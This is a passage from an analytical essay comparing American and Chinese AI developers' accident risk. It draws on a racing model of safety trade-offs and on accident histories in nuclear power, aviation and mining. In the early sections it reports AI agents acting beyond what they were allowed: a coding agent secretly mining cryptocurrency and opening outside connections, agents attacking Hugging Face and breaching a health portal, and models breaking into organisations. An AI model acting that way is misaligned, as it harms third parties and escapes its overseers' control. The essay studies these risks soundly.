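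Chinese developers have publicly reported at least one accident of this last kind. *Let It Flow*, a paper from the end of 2025 by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes an incident during the training of the team's coding agent, ROME. The agent diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer, although nobody had told it to do either. The team found out through alerts from Alibaba's cloud firewall and first suspected an ordinary security problem. The account comes from the team alone. The harm it describes is less than that of the Hugging Face attack, but the agent was also much less capable, so these accidents are not limited to frontier models.

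Even a complete list of accidents would not show which country's developers are more careless, because American companies probably run many more agents. Companies also rarely publish how many agents they run, for how long or with what access. The 2026 incidents are good evidence that American developers have lost control of very capable agents, but they don't show that Chinese developers would have done better.

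### American resistance to rules and Chinese promises of control

The other half of the case against American developers is political. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". Without binding rules, safety depends heavily on the companies' own promises, and Anthropic has already weakened its commitment to pause if its safeguards prove inadequate.

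A larger lead might not change this attitude. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, points out that China has consistently been months behind on tests, yet Americans keep describing it as about to catch up. She thinks the fear is more psychological than technical. If so, people will keep using "get ahead first" as an argument against regulation however large the lead becomes.

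Chinese leaders talk about AI very differently from American leaders. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments must ensure AI is "always under human control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and urged his listeners to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi, *Full text*, official English version, 2026). Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) reported that nine days earlier he had told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". The host of The Cognitive Revolution thinks Xi sounds like a safety hawk compared with Vance.

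Western readers may misread Xi's words. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, explains in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026) that the phrase about human control does refer to humanity keeping control of AI, but has been standard in Chinese policy since 2021. "Loss of control" is vaguer and can refer to industrial systems that go wrong. China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI was mostly about forbidden content. Even so, Sheehan found the end of the speech much stronger than usual. He expects it to help people in China who work on preventing loss of control, because those who can quote Xi have a better chance of getting money and approval for their projects.

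A sceptic would reply that China gives up very little by promising to control the most dangerous systems, because it can't yet build them, and that it would gain if the promise persuaded the Americans to slow down. Xi was also trying to win over other countries. *Forum*, from Stanford's DigiChina, describes the conference as a crucial venue for Beijing to offer an alternative model of AI development, and Xi spent much of the speech promising training and technology to poorer countries. At a Politburo session in 2025, he stressed that China should achieve superiority in AI, while also calling for new laws and monitoring of risks, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He evidently worries about the risks of AI, but he has not said that he would accept second place to avoid them.

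Actions that set back a government's own industry are better evidence of its priorities than speeches. The Cognitive Revolution reports that for about six months in 2023, the Chinese government did not let companies launch their answers to ChatGPT while officials wrote the standards. This held back an industry that was already behind, which shows that Beijing is willing to slow its own developers. But it was worried that chatbots might criticise the party, and it would not necessarily delay a model over the risk that it might escape.

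Xi's support for open-source AI in the same speech also fits badly with his promise of control, because a developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. Chinese officials may be relaxed about this because they believe they could remove a dangerous model from the Chinese internet. The host of The Cognitive Revolution finds that plausible, but points out that no other government could do it, so the release would be permanent outside China.

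The American government's actions do not match its speeches either. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how best to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about safety and national security. A government that dislikes regulation can therefore still intervene when a particular model worries it. But intervening at release would not have protected the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into during testing.

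## The case that rivalry matters and nationality does not

Drexel and Kelley disagree with their critics about which country's developers are more dangerous. Other writers attribute the danger to a technical problem that no country has solved, and to rivalry that leaves too little time to solve it.

### A problem that no country has solved

In his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued against the plan for democracies to reach AGI first. Winning the race is worthwhile only if the winner can control what it has built, and nobody yet knows how to control a system far more capable than people. Once a system escapes its operators' control, it no longer serves their country. If it shuts down power grids around the world, the harm will be much the same whether American or Chinese engineers lost control of it.

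Sheehan makes the same technical point in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), writing that even the leading scientists, in Silicon Valley or Shanghai, don't know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. The known accidents fit this, since agents from both OpenAI and a team affiliated with Alibaba did harm that nobody had asked for.

But developers who share an unsolved problem may not be equally careful. Developers who can't guarantee that an agent will behave safely can still isolate it properly, monitor it and switch it off, and some may do this better than others. Sheehan himself writes that research on the safety of the most advanced systems has a longer history in the United States than in China, while China has more experience requiring companies to register and test their models.

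How much such differences matter depends on how capable the systems are. A well-built test environment can probably contain most of today's agents, so a careful developer should have fewer accidents than a careless one. If a system could defeat every known precaution, careful and careless developers would fail alike, and their nationality would stop mattering. Tegmark's argument is therefore stronger for future systems than for present ones.

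If a loss of control would be as bad for the developer's own country as for its rival, both countries have good reason to be careful, and it isn't obvious why either would take risks.

### Why a team that fears disaster still cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. The losers' precautions don't affect the outcome, because the losers never finish.

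Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad each team thinks it would be if a rival won. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth *s(1 − e)* to it. Or it can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s − Δ*. It would then win, and its chance of success would be just below *s − Δ* as well. Overtaking pays if

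*s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e*

The leader can therefore take precautions up to Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If it takes more, the follower cuts its safety, and the leader has to cut its own to stay in front. If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe. So the leader's safety is Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

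With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

For example, if enmity is 0.4 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, accepting defeat is worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to the follower and overtaking is worth almost 0.5, so the follower overtakes. At a safety level of 0.5, accepting defeat is worth 0.3 and overtaking slightly less, so the follower accepts defeat.

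Nationality is not a variable in the formula, so it can affect the risk only by changing the lead or the enmity. A Chinese developer 0.2 ahead of a hostile American one would be exactly as dangerous as an American developer 0.2 ahead of an equally hostile Chinese one.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. A leading American team has to cut corners because of how much its Chinese rival dreads an American victory, and its own dread of a Chinese victory has no effect on the result while it is ahead.

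The model is useful because it shows that two teams can make a disaster likely even if both fear it and neither is reckless. Its percentages are not forecasts. A follower could erase a lead of 0.2 by giving up a fifth of all possible precautions, but nobody knows how many months of progress that lead represents.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know less about each other. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The lower μ is, the easier it is for a team to win by cutting corners rather than by skill. The table below applies their formulas with μ set to 2.

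| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capabilities | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in all three situations, whatever the value of μ. Extra teams usually increase it, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, with μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

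Surprisingly, in this model of the race, the risk is lowest when no team knows where it stands. When all the teams know, a leader with a close rival knows that it must cut its precautions to stay ahead. By this reasoning, published measurements of how many months Chinese AI models trail American ones could make the race more dangerous. But governments also use these measurements to decide which AI models need safeguards, a benefit that the model of the race leaves out.

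The result on the number of teams matters for nationality because companies race each other, as countries do. Competition between companies contributed to the Uber crash, for example. The lead in the formula is the gap between the best two teams, wherever they are. If both were American and every team had the same enmity, the distance to the best Chinese team would not affect the leader's safety.

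When enmity is unequal, the
 closest rival may not be the one that limits the leader's safety. Suppose an American leader has an American rival 0.1 behind it with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival 0.3 behind it with an enmity of 0.9. The American rival would tolerate a safety level of up to 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 before trying to overtake, but the Chinese rival would tolerate only 0.3/0.9 = 0.33. The leader has to satisfy both, so the Chinese rival determines its safety despite being three times as far behind. These invented numbers show how a foreign competitor could make a developer more careless than a domestic one would. The cause would be the enmity between the two governments, and the effect would be the same if the countries changed places.

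### Countries that weigh risk differently

The model's conclusion that nationality is irrelevant is partly an assumption, because its teams differ only in capability. They all dislike disaster equally, estimate its probability correctly and give up the same amount of speed for a given amount of safety. Anyone who agrees with Drexel and Kelley that a challenger accepts more risk than the leading country would reject these assumptions.

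Suppose the follower believes the chance of disaster is half the true figure. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader could previously keep its safety level at 0.5 without being overtaken. To overtake it now, the follower would have to cut its safety to just below 0.3. It would think its chance of success was about 65 percent, when the true figure was below 30 percent. Because it values defeat at only 0.45, it would overtake. The leader can prevent this only by reducing its safety to 0.2, because the follower would then need a safety level below zero to win.

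The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent, even though the careless team still loses. If Chinese officials really did not see the danger, they could make American AI less safe too. If China were ahead, American officials who dismissed the danger would have the same effect on Chinese AI.

The leader's own attitude can also matter, because Δ/e is only the highest safety level it can choose and still be certain of winning. In the model, a leader always chooses that maximum, since extra speed is worth nothing once victory is certain. But a real company can earn money by releasing its product a few months sooner. A leader that could choose a safety level of 0.8 but settled for 0.3 would be more dangerous than one that chose its maximum of 0.5. Differences in law and company habits, which the model leaves out, might explain why one leader chooses its maximum and another doesn't.

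Another assumption is that a disaster is equally bad for every team. That is reasonable for a catastrophe that would harm everyone, but many accidents mainly hurt outsiders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. A breach like that hurts OpenAI only to the extent that courts, regulators or customers penalize it, and the penalties vary between countries. The claim that nationality makes no difference is therefore more convincing for global catastrophes than for ordinary accidents.

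The model also has a single finish line, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and can learn from small failures before a large one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model could include enmity that differs between teams, uncertain capabilities and a race that unfolds over time. These changes could alter the percentages a great deal, but they would not remove the basic reason to cut corners, because precautions would still take time and a hostile rival would still be close behind.

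### Whether export controls make the race safer

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Developers need large numbers of chips to train and run their models, so the restrictions should lengthen the American lead. A longer lead would give American developers more time for precautions. But the restrictions may also convince China that the United States means to use AI against it, and so increase enmity.

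In the two-team model, export controls improve safety only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Suppose they increase the lead from 0.2 to 0.3. If enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the leader's safety improves from 0.5 to 0.6. If enmity rises to 0.7, safety falls to 0.43. If enmity was already at 1, the highest value the model allows, any increase in the lead improves safety. People who think Beijing already regards an American victory as a disaster therefore have a better reason to support controls than people who think relations could still get much worse.

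In November 2026 the American government went further and tightened its rules on remote access to computing power. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* explains that Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia to use chips they could not buy. China's Commerce Ministry called the new rules an attempt to suppress the country's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The ministry had already threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported.

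The ministry's anger is only weak evidence of greater enmity in the model's sense, because governments complain about all kinds of trade restrictions. In the same week, Xi broke with nearly five decades of precedent by greeting Trump at the airport. We can't tell from the complaint or the welcome how bad Chinese leaders think it would be if an American company built a very powerful AI first.

It is also uncertain how much of a lead the controls provide. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If so, the controls could work for a long time, but they also give China a stronger reason to end its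 dependence on American chips. Sheehan adds that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power.

Even a long lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to take precautions. AsiaOne reports that Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks, which is an argument about misuse rather than accidents. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His statement and the answers Qian heard in Washington suggest that the government would use extra months to get further ahead, though the companies might still use some of that time for testing.

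Rivalry between American companies limits the benefit too. In the example with three teams, suppose controls pushed the Chinese rival from 0.3 to 0.6 behind the leader, without increasing its enmity. It would then tolerate a safety level of 0.67, but the American rival would still tolerate only 0.5. The leader's safety would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 and stay there even if the Chinese team fell further behind.

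Another argument for the controls doesn't depend on the race. If they keep Chinese systems less capable and less widely used, they reduce exposure to accidents from those systems, whatever American developers do with their lead. But a Chinese developer short of computing power may run fewer tests. Export controls probably reduce the danger from Chinese systems in the short run. Their effect on American safety could go either way, because it depends on Chinese attitudes, which nobody has measured, and on whether American developers show restraint, which they have not done so far.

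### Talks between Washington and Beijing

If rivalry causes accidents, diplomacy might prevent some. The American and Chinese governments first tried this in Switzerland in 2024, with poor results. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Even so, the two countries agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

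The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments. By September, American and Chinese officials had held a first dialogue on AI during a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Their official statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

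The incident channel would mainly reduce the harm an accident does once it has begun. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A quick message could help the victims stop the attack and keep their government from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliating.

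But a government can pass on only what it knows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to share. A hotline would not have helped during the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were behind it. And if Chinese officials hide bad news from their superiors, as Drexel and Kelley fear, the superiors can't warn Washington.

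The dialogue could also affect what happens before an accident. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about a rival's testing and safeguards will assume that it has abandoned safety to win the race. In the race model, this assumption can make disaster more likely. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, a leader that chooses a safety level of 0.5 stays ahead only if the follower keeps its own at 0.3 or more. A leader that wrongly believes the follower has dropped every precaution must lower its safety level to 0.2 to be sure of winning, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent.

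Information about a rival's precautions can make a race safer, while information about its capabilities tends to make it more dangerous. The two are hard to separate. Sheehan notes that working out how to test for a dangerous capability can come close to working out how to build it. He would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. Making the follower's AI safer matters because both countries' systems are in use at once, and an accident with either could cross borders. The race model leaves out this benefit because only the winner's AI matters in it.

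Sheehan also argues that the United States should not relax its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, because a government that takes precautions only as a concession will take them half-heartedly. The way the talks are organised makes such a bargain tempting. The two officials who led the September dialogue, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, also run the trade negotiations, and officials were preparing the next round within the same framework, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, published by UDN.

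On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, soon after the new chip rules. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. On 30 November, the United States warned its companies about growing risks in China, and Beijing accused Washington of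 smearing China.

Gilad Abiri suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, that the Chinese and US governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The race model gives a strong reason for a common minimum level of safety. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If both teams had to keep their safety at 0.5 or more, the leader could raise its safety to 0.7 and the follower could not legally overtake it. The chance of disaster would fall to 30 percent, even with the same enmity between the teams.

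If the minimum applied only to the leader, the follower could win the race by cutting its safety to just below 0.3. This is why each government is reluctant to regulate alone and would want proof that the other side's developers were complying. Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, and he hopes instead that each country will take precautions for its own security. In the model, a leader can take precautions without losing the race, but only up to a safety level of Δ/e.

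## Whether other technologies had more accidents in some countries than in others

The race model leaves out law and company habits, so it can't show whether they make one country's developers more careful than another's. AI's accident record is too short to settle the question, but nuclear power, biological research, aviation and mining have much longer records. If authoritarian states are more accident-prone, accidents in these fields should happen more often there, do more harm each time, or both.

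### Three reactor accidents

Drexel and Kelley begin with Chernobyl, but two of the three best-known accidents at nuclear power stations happened in democracies.

| | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Fukushima Daiichi, Japan, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Strong containment building, which held | Unstable at low power, no full containment | Backup power that a tsunami could flood |
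| Regulator | Separate from the promoters of nuclear power | Little power over the industry | Part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power |
| Disclosure | Within hours, but confused and too reassuring | After nearly three days | Immediate, but the owner took two months to admit the meltdowns |
| Harm | No proven deaths | About 30 deaths within months, thousands of thyroid cancers, a disputed number of later deaths | One death officially attributed to radiation, more than 2,000 linked to the evacuation |

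One large accident per country can't show which kind of state has them more often. But the American and Soviet accidents both followed a similar failure to warn operators about a known danger. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at a plant in Ohio. An engineer at the manufacturer wanted to warn other operators, but no warning reached Three Mile Island, where the same kind of valve stuck open 18 months later. In the Soviet Union, tests at another plant in 1983 showed that lowering the control rods could briefly speed up the reaction in reactors like Chernobyl's. The operators at Chernobyl didn't know how dangerous this could be, and lowered the rods moments before the explosion.

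A free press did not help the Americans, because newspapers rarely report a stuck valve that harms nobody. After Three Mile Island, American power companies set up an institute to share information about such faults.

Soviet secrecy made the Chernobyl accident worse. Officials waited about 36 hours before evacuating the nearest town, and they announced the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Children in the region kept drinking milk contaminated with radioactive iodine, which caused many of the thyroid cancers. Japan began restricting contaminated milk about ten days after the tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident. But the Japanese government also withheld forecasts of where the fallout would drift, and some evacuees fled into its path.

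Fukushima is the strongest evidence that democracies can have captured regulators. In the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that the bureaucracy regulating nuclear power was also responsible for promoting it, and that the industry habitually resisted regulators and covered up small accidents. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the inquiry found the relationship between the regulator and TEPCO, the plant's owner, amounted to "regulatory capture". Japan had elections and a free press, but it still had the kind of officials Drexel and Kelley fear, who protect themselves at the public's expense.

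Kurokawa also called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed the country's habits of obedience and reluctance to question authority. He thought other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done no better. The Onagawa nuclear plant is evidence against this. It was closer to the centre of the earthquake but shut down safely, largely because its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on higher ground. Tohoku Electric was also Japanese and had the same regulator as Fukushima's owner, but it took the threat of tsunamis more seriously.

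Democracy made more difference after the accident. The Japanese inquiry held 900 hours of hearings, and its report harshly criticised many individuals and organisations. When Soviet officials explained Chernobyl to foreign experts in August 1986, they put most of the blame on the operators and played down the faults in the reactor's design. The experts did not fully correct this account until 1992. Still, public memory can fade in a democracy too. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022) carried out its own review ten years after the disaster, and noted that neither the government's inquiry nor parliament's seemed to be planning a similar review.

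### Leaks from laboratories

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. An international treaty had banned biological weapons, so the authorities had a strong motive to lie. They blamed tainted meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. The Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. An honest warning would probably have saved lives, because some victims fell ill as late as six weeks after the leak, and antibiotics can protect people who have inhaled spores but have no symptoms yet.

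Laboratories in democracies have made comparable mistakes. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle nearby. In 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland discovered that a US Army site at Dugway, Utah, had sent it live anthrax instead of dead spores, a mistake the army had been making for about a decade. Nobody died in either case, and both governments informed the public within days. The Dugway shipments show that a dangerous error can continue for years in an open society if nobody checks for it.

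Sverdlovsk is an extreme case for comparing regimes, since democracies also keep some military accidents secret. The virus that causes SARS allows a closer comparison, because laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing all caught it within a period of about eight months. In late 2003, one researcher fell ill in Singapore and another in Taiwan, but neither infected anyone else. In Beijing, two laboratory workers caught the virus in the spring of 2004, and the outbreak grew to nine cases and one death. Doctors took several weeks to recognise the first case. The government then announced the outbreak, and the head of the national disease-control centre later resigned. Slow diagnosis may explain the spread better than fear of superiors does, and three incidents are too few to establish a pattern.

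### Deaths on airliners

Aviation is the best-measured case, because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year and a crashed airliner is hard to hide. Barnett (2010), in *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records*, compared countries by the risk of dying on a randomly chosen scheduled flight:

*death risk per flight = sum of the share of passengers killed in each crash ÷ number of flights*

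A crash that kills all 28 passengers counts as 1, while a crash that kills 28 out of 280 counts as 0.1. The measure therefore doesn't depend on how many seats were full.

Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided countries into three groups. The First World includes the United States, Japan and Western Europe. The advancing group includes China, India, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan, and the rest are less developed. The table combines his results for 2000–07, from INFORMS's *Airline Passengers in Developing Countries Face 13 Times Risk of Crash* (2010), with later figures from Barnett (2019), *Airline Safety*.

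| Airlines from | Death risk per flight, 2000–07 | Death risk per flight, 2008–17 |
|---|---|---|
| First World | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 21.6 million |
| Advancing countries | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 7.5 million |
| China alone | not separated | 1 in 65.2 million |
| Advancing countries except China | not separated | 1 in 4.8 million |
| Less developed countries | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 800,000 |

So an airline's nationality mattered a great deal. In the first period, a passenger on an airline from an advancing country was seven times as likely to die as one on a First World airline. But the groups follow economic development more closely than regime type. The advancing group included both democracies such as India and Taiwan and autocracies such as China and the United Arab Emirates, and the differences in risk within each group in 2000–07 were small enough to be due to chance.

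Barnett was puzzled that countries approaching First World incomes did not have First World air safety. He pointed to surveys in which their people were about as deferential to authority as people in poorer countries, which could make a co-pilot reluctant to challenge a captain. He called this speculation. Barnett (2013), in *Moving Up*, later found that the advancing countries had cut their risk to 1 in 6.6 million in 2008–12. Measured per passenger, their risk was 1 in 16 million against 1 in 18 million for the richest countries, a difference that could easily be chance. These figures weaken his explanation, because national culture is unlikely to have changed that much in a few years.

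China's figure for 2008–17 comes from a single fatal crash, at Yichun in 2010, which killed fewer than half of the people on board. If everyone had died, the risk would have been about 1 in 30 million, still lower than the First World's. But one crash is too little evidence to show that Chinese airlines were safer than American ones. The data do show that China no longer belonged with the other advancing countries, because at their rate Chinese airlines would have had the equivalent of about six crashes with no survivors over the decade.

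By 2018–22, China was in the safest of three tiers of countries for air travel, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The second tier, which included India, South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, had about the same risk as the first, 1 death per 80 million passenger boardings. The risk in the third tier was 36.5 times as high as in the first. The persistent gap is between the third tier and the other two, which include both democracies and autocracies.

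These statistics classify accidents by the airline's nationality, but the question about AI concerns the developer's nationality. Airlines worldwide fly Boeing and Airbus planes, so differences in airline safety come mainly from maintenance, training, airports and supervision. The AI equivalent of an airline's nationality would be the country where people use a model.

The Boeing 737 Max, an American plane, is a better parallel for a developer's mistakes. Two of these planes, both flown by foreign airlines, crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The American regulator was respected, but it had left much of the certification work to Boeing and failed to catch the fault. China began the worldwide grounding of the plane, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. The American regulator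 followed two days later.

### How South Korea and China made their airlines safer

South Korea's aviation accident record changed quickly, which would be hard if nationality determined safety. Korean Air had seven serious accidents in the 1990s, according to ABC News' *Korean Air upgrades service, image*. South Korea was already a democracy by then. The worst accident, in Guam in 1997, killed 228 of the 254 people on board. American investigators partly blamed the other two cockpit crew members for failing to check the captain's approach properly.

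The Los Angeles Times' *Korean Air Says It's on Safe Path to Recovery* (2002) reports that Delta Air Lines stopped selling seats on Korean Air flights after a Korean Air cargo jet crashed in Shanghai in April 1999. New managers began a $200 million safety programme. They bought crash-warning systems, hired foreign pilots and American safety experts, and tightened the rules on flying in bad weather. They also told captains to listen to their crews, which led to many complaints to the chairman. David Greenberg, a former Delta executive, took charge of flight safety. Ionides, in the trade publication FlightGlobal, quoted him as saying that the airline had carried out very few of its planned changes before he arrived.

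In August 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration restricted South Korean airlines' operations in the United States. It lifted the restrictions that December, after deciding that South Korea's oversight met international standards. From 2008 to 2012, no passenger died on a South Korean airline. But in December 2024, a plane belonging to the South Korean airline Jeju Air crashed at Muan, killing 179 people.

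Hierarchy in the cockpit had been dangerous at Korean Air, so culture partly explains its accidents. But the airline changed how its pilots worked without waiting for the rest of Korean society to change. The threat of losing American customers gave it a strong reason to do so.

China is the more important case because its government remained authoritarian throughout. In the second half of 1992, five crashes there killed 310 people, more than a fifth of that year's deaths in civilian air crashes worldwide. The Los Angeles Times article *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* (1993) reported that state newspapers blamed lax management and airlines that had expanded too fast and let pilots fly overtime. Vice Premier Zhu Rongji said that tolerating such failures would be a crime against the people. Censorship evidently allowed harsh criticism, at least when senior leaders wanted it.

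*How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record* (Pasztor, 2007) describes China's aviation reforms. In June 1994, days after the new head of the country's aviation agency approved the disclosure of scores of near-accidents, a plane crashed near Xi'an, killing all 160 people on board. Boeing, which feared that crashes would hurt its sales, offered free safety courses and simulator time. China rewrote its aviation rules with help from Boeing and later the FAA. At crucial moments, Chinese officials threatened to stop deliveries of new aircraft until airlines took safety seriously.

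The crashes continued, and two in the spring of 2002 killed more than 240 people. The leadership then put Yang Yuanyuan, a pilot, in charge of the agency and made clear that he had to meet world standards. He limited the creation of new airlines and temporarily banned domestic flights after midnight. Fuller adds in *China's Air Safety Overhaul* that Yang could shut down airlines that broke the rules and dismiss ineffective regulators. When a regional jet crashed in 2004, Yang let foreign investigators visit the site within hours. China also allowed the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, to audit its airlines and publish the results.

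Boeing calculated that the accident rate of Chinese airlines had fallen to about a tenth of its mid-1990s level. Flying was getting safer everywhere, but in Barnett's figures the worldwide risk of death only halved from one decade to the next. Newer planes must have helped, and it is impossible to tell how much each reform contributed. Still, China's record is strong evidence that good safety practice is possible under one-party rule. Fuller attributes the improvement mainly to an accountable official with a clear mandate and to China's willingness to copy foreign rules.

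This openness depended on the government's consent. In March 2022 a China Eastern airliner dived into a hillside, killing all 132 people on board. Someone in the cockpit had apparently cut off the fuel to both engines, so the crash may have been deliberate. China has published no full report, reportedly citing national security (The Straits Times, *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash*, 2026). The flight data became public in May 2026 only because the United States released them under its freedom of information law (AsiaOne, *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off*, 2026). India, by comparison, published a preliminary report on the Air India crash of June 2025, in which both engines had also lost their fuel supply.

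### When promotions depend on accident statistics

A death in a remote coal mine is easier to leave out of the records than an airliner crash, which attracts attention in any country. Chinese officials have had a strong incentive to leave mine deaths out. In 2004 the government gave each province annual "death ceilings" for several kinds of accident, including coal mine accidents, and officials in a province that exceeded a ceiling became less likely to be promoted.

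Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared reported deaths with these ceilings. In every category of accident, the number of provinces dropped sharply just above the ceiling. If officials reported honestly and accidents were largely a matter of luck, a province with a ceiling of 100 would be about as likely to report 101 deaths as 99. Some officials may have closed dangerous mines in December to stay under the limit, which would have saved lives, but such exact compliance suggests that many of them manipulated the figures.

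The programme may still have made people safer. Accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. Fisman and Wang take this as a sign that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other, but it could also be that more officials in these provinces had a reason to hide deaths. Officially, deaths in Chinese coal mines fell from almost 7,000 in 2002 to a little over 300 in 2019. The government closed thousands of small mines in those years, so much of the fall is probably real, but nobody can tell exactly how much from the official totals.

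Official accident figures from China deserve less trust when officials' careers depend on them. Underreporting makes a dangerous industry look safe, which limits comparisons between countries. Democracies have this problem too. The Japanese utility TEPCO admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records at its nuclear plants, nine years before the Fukushima disaster.

### Comparisons across many countries

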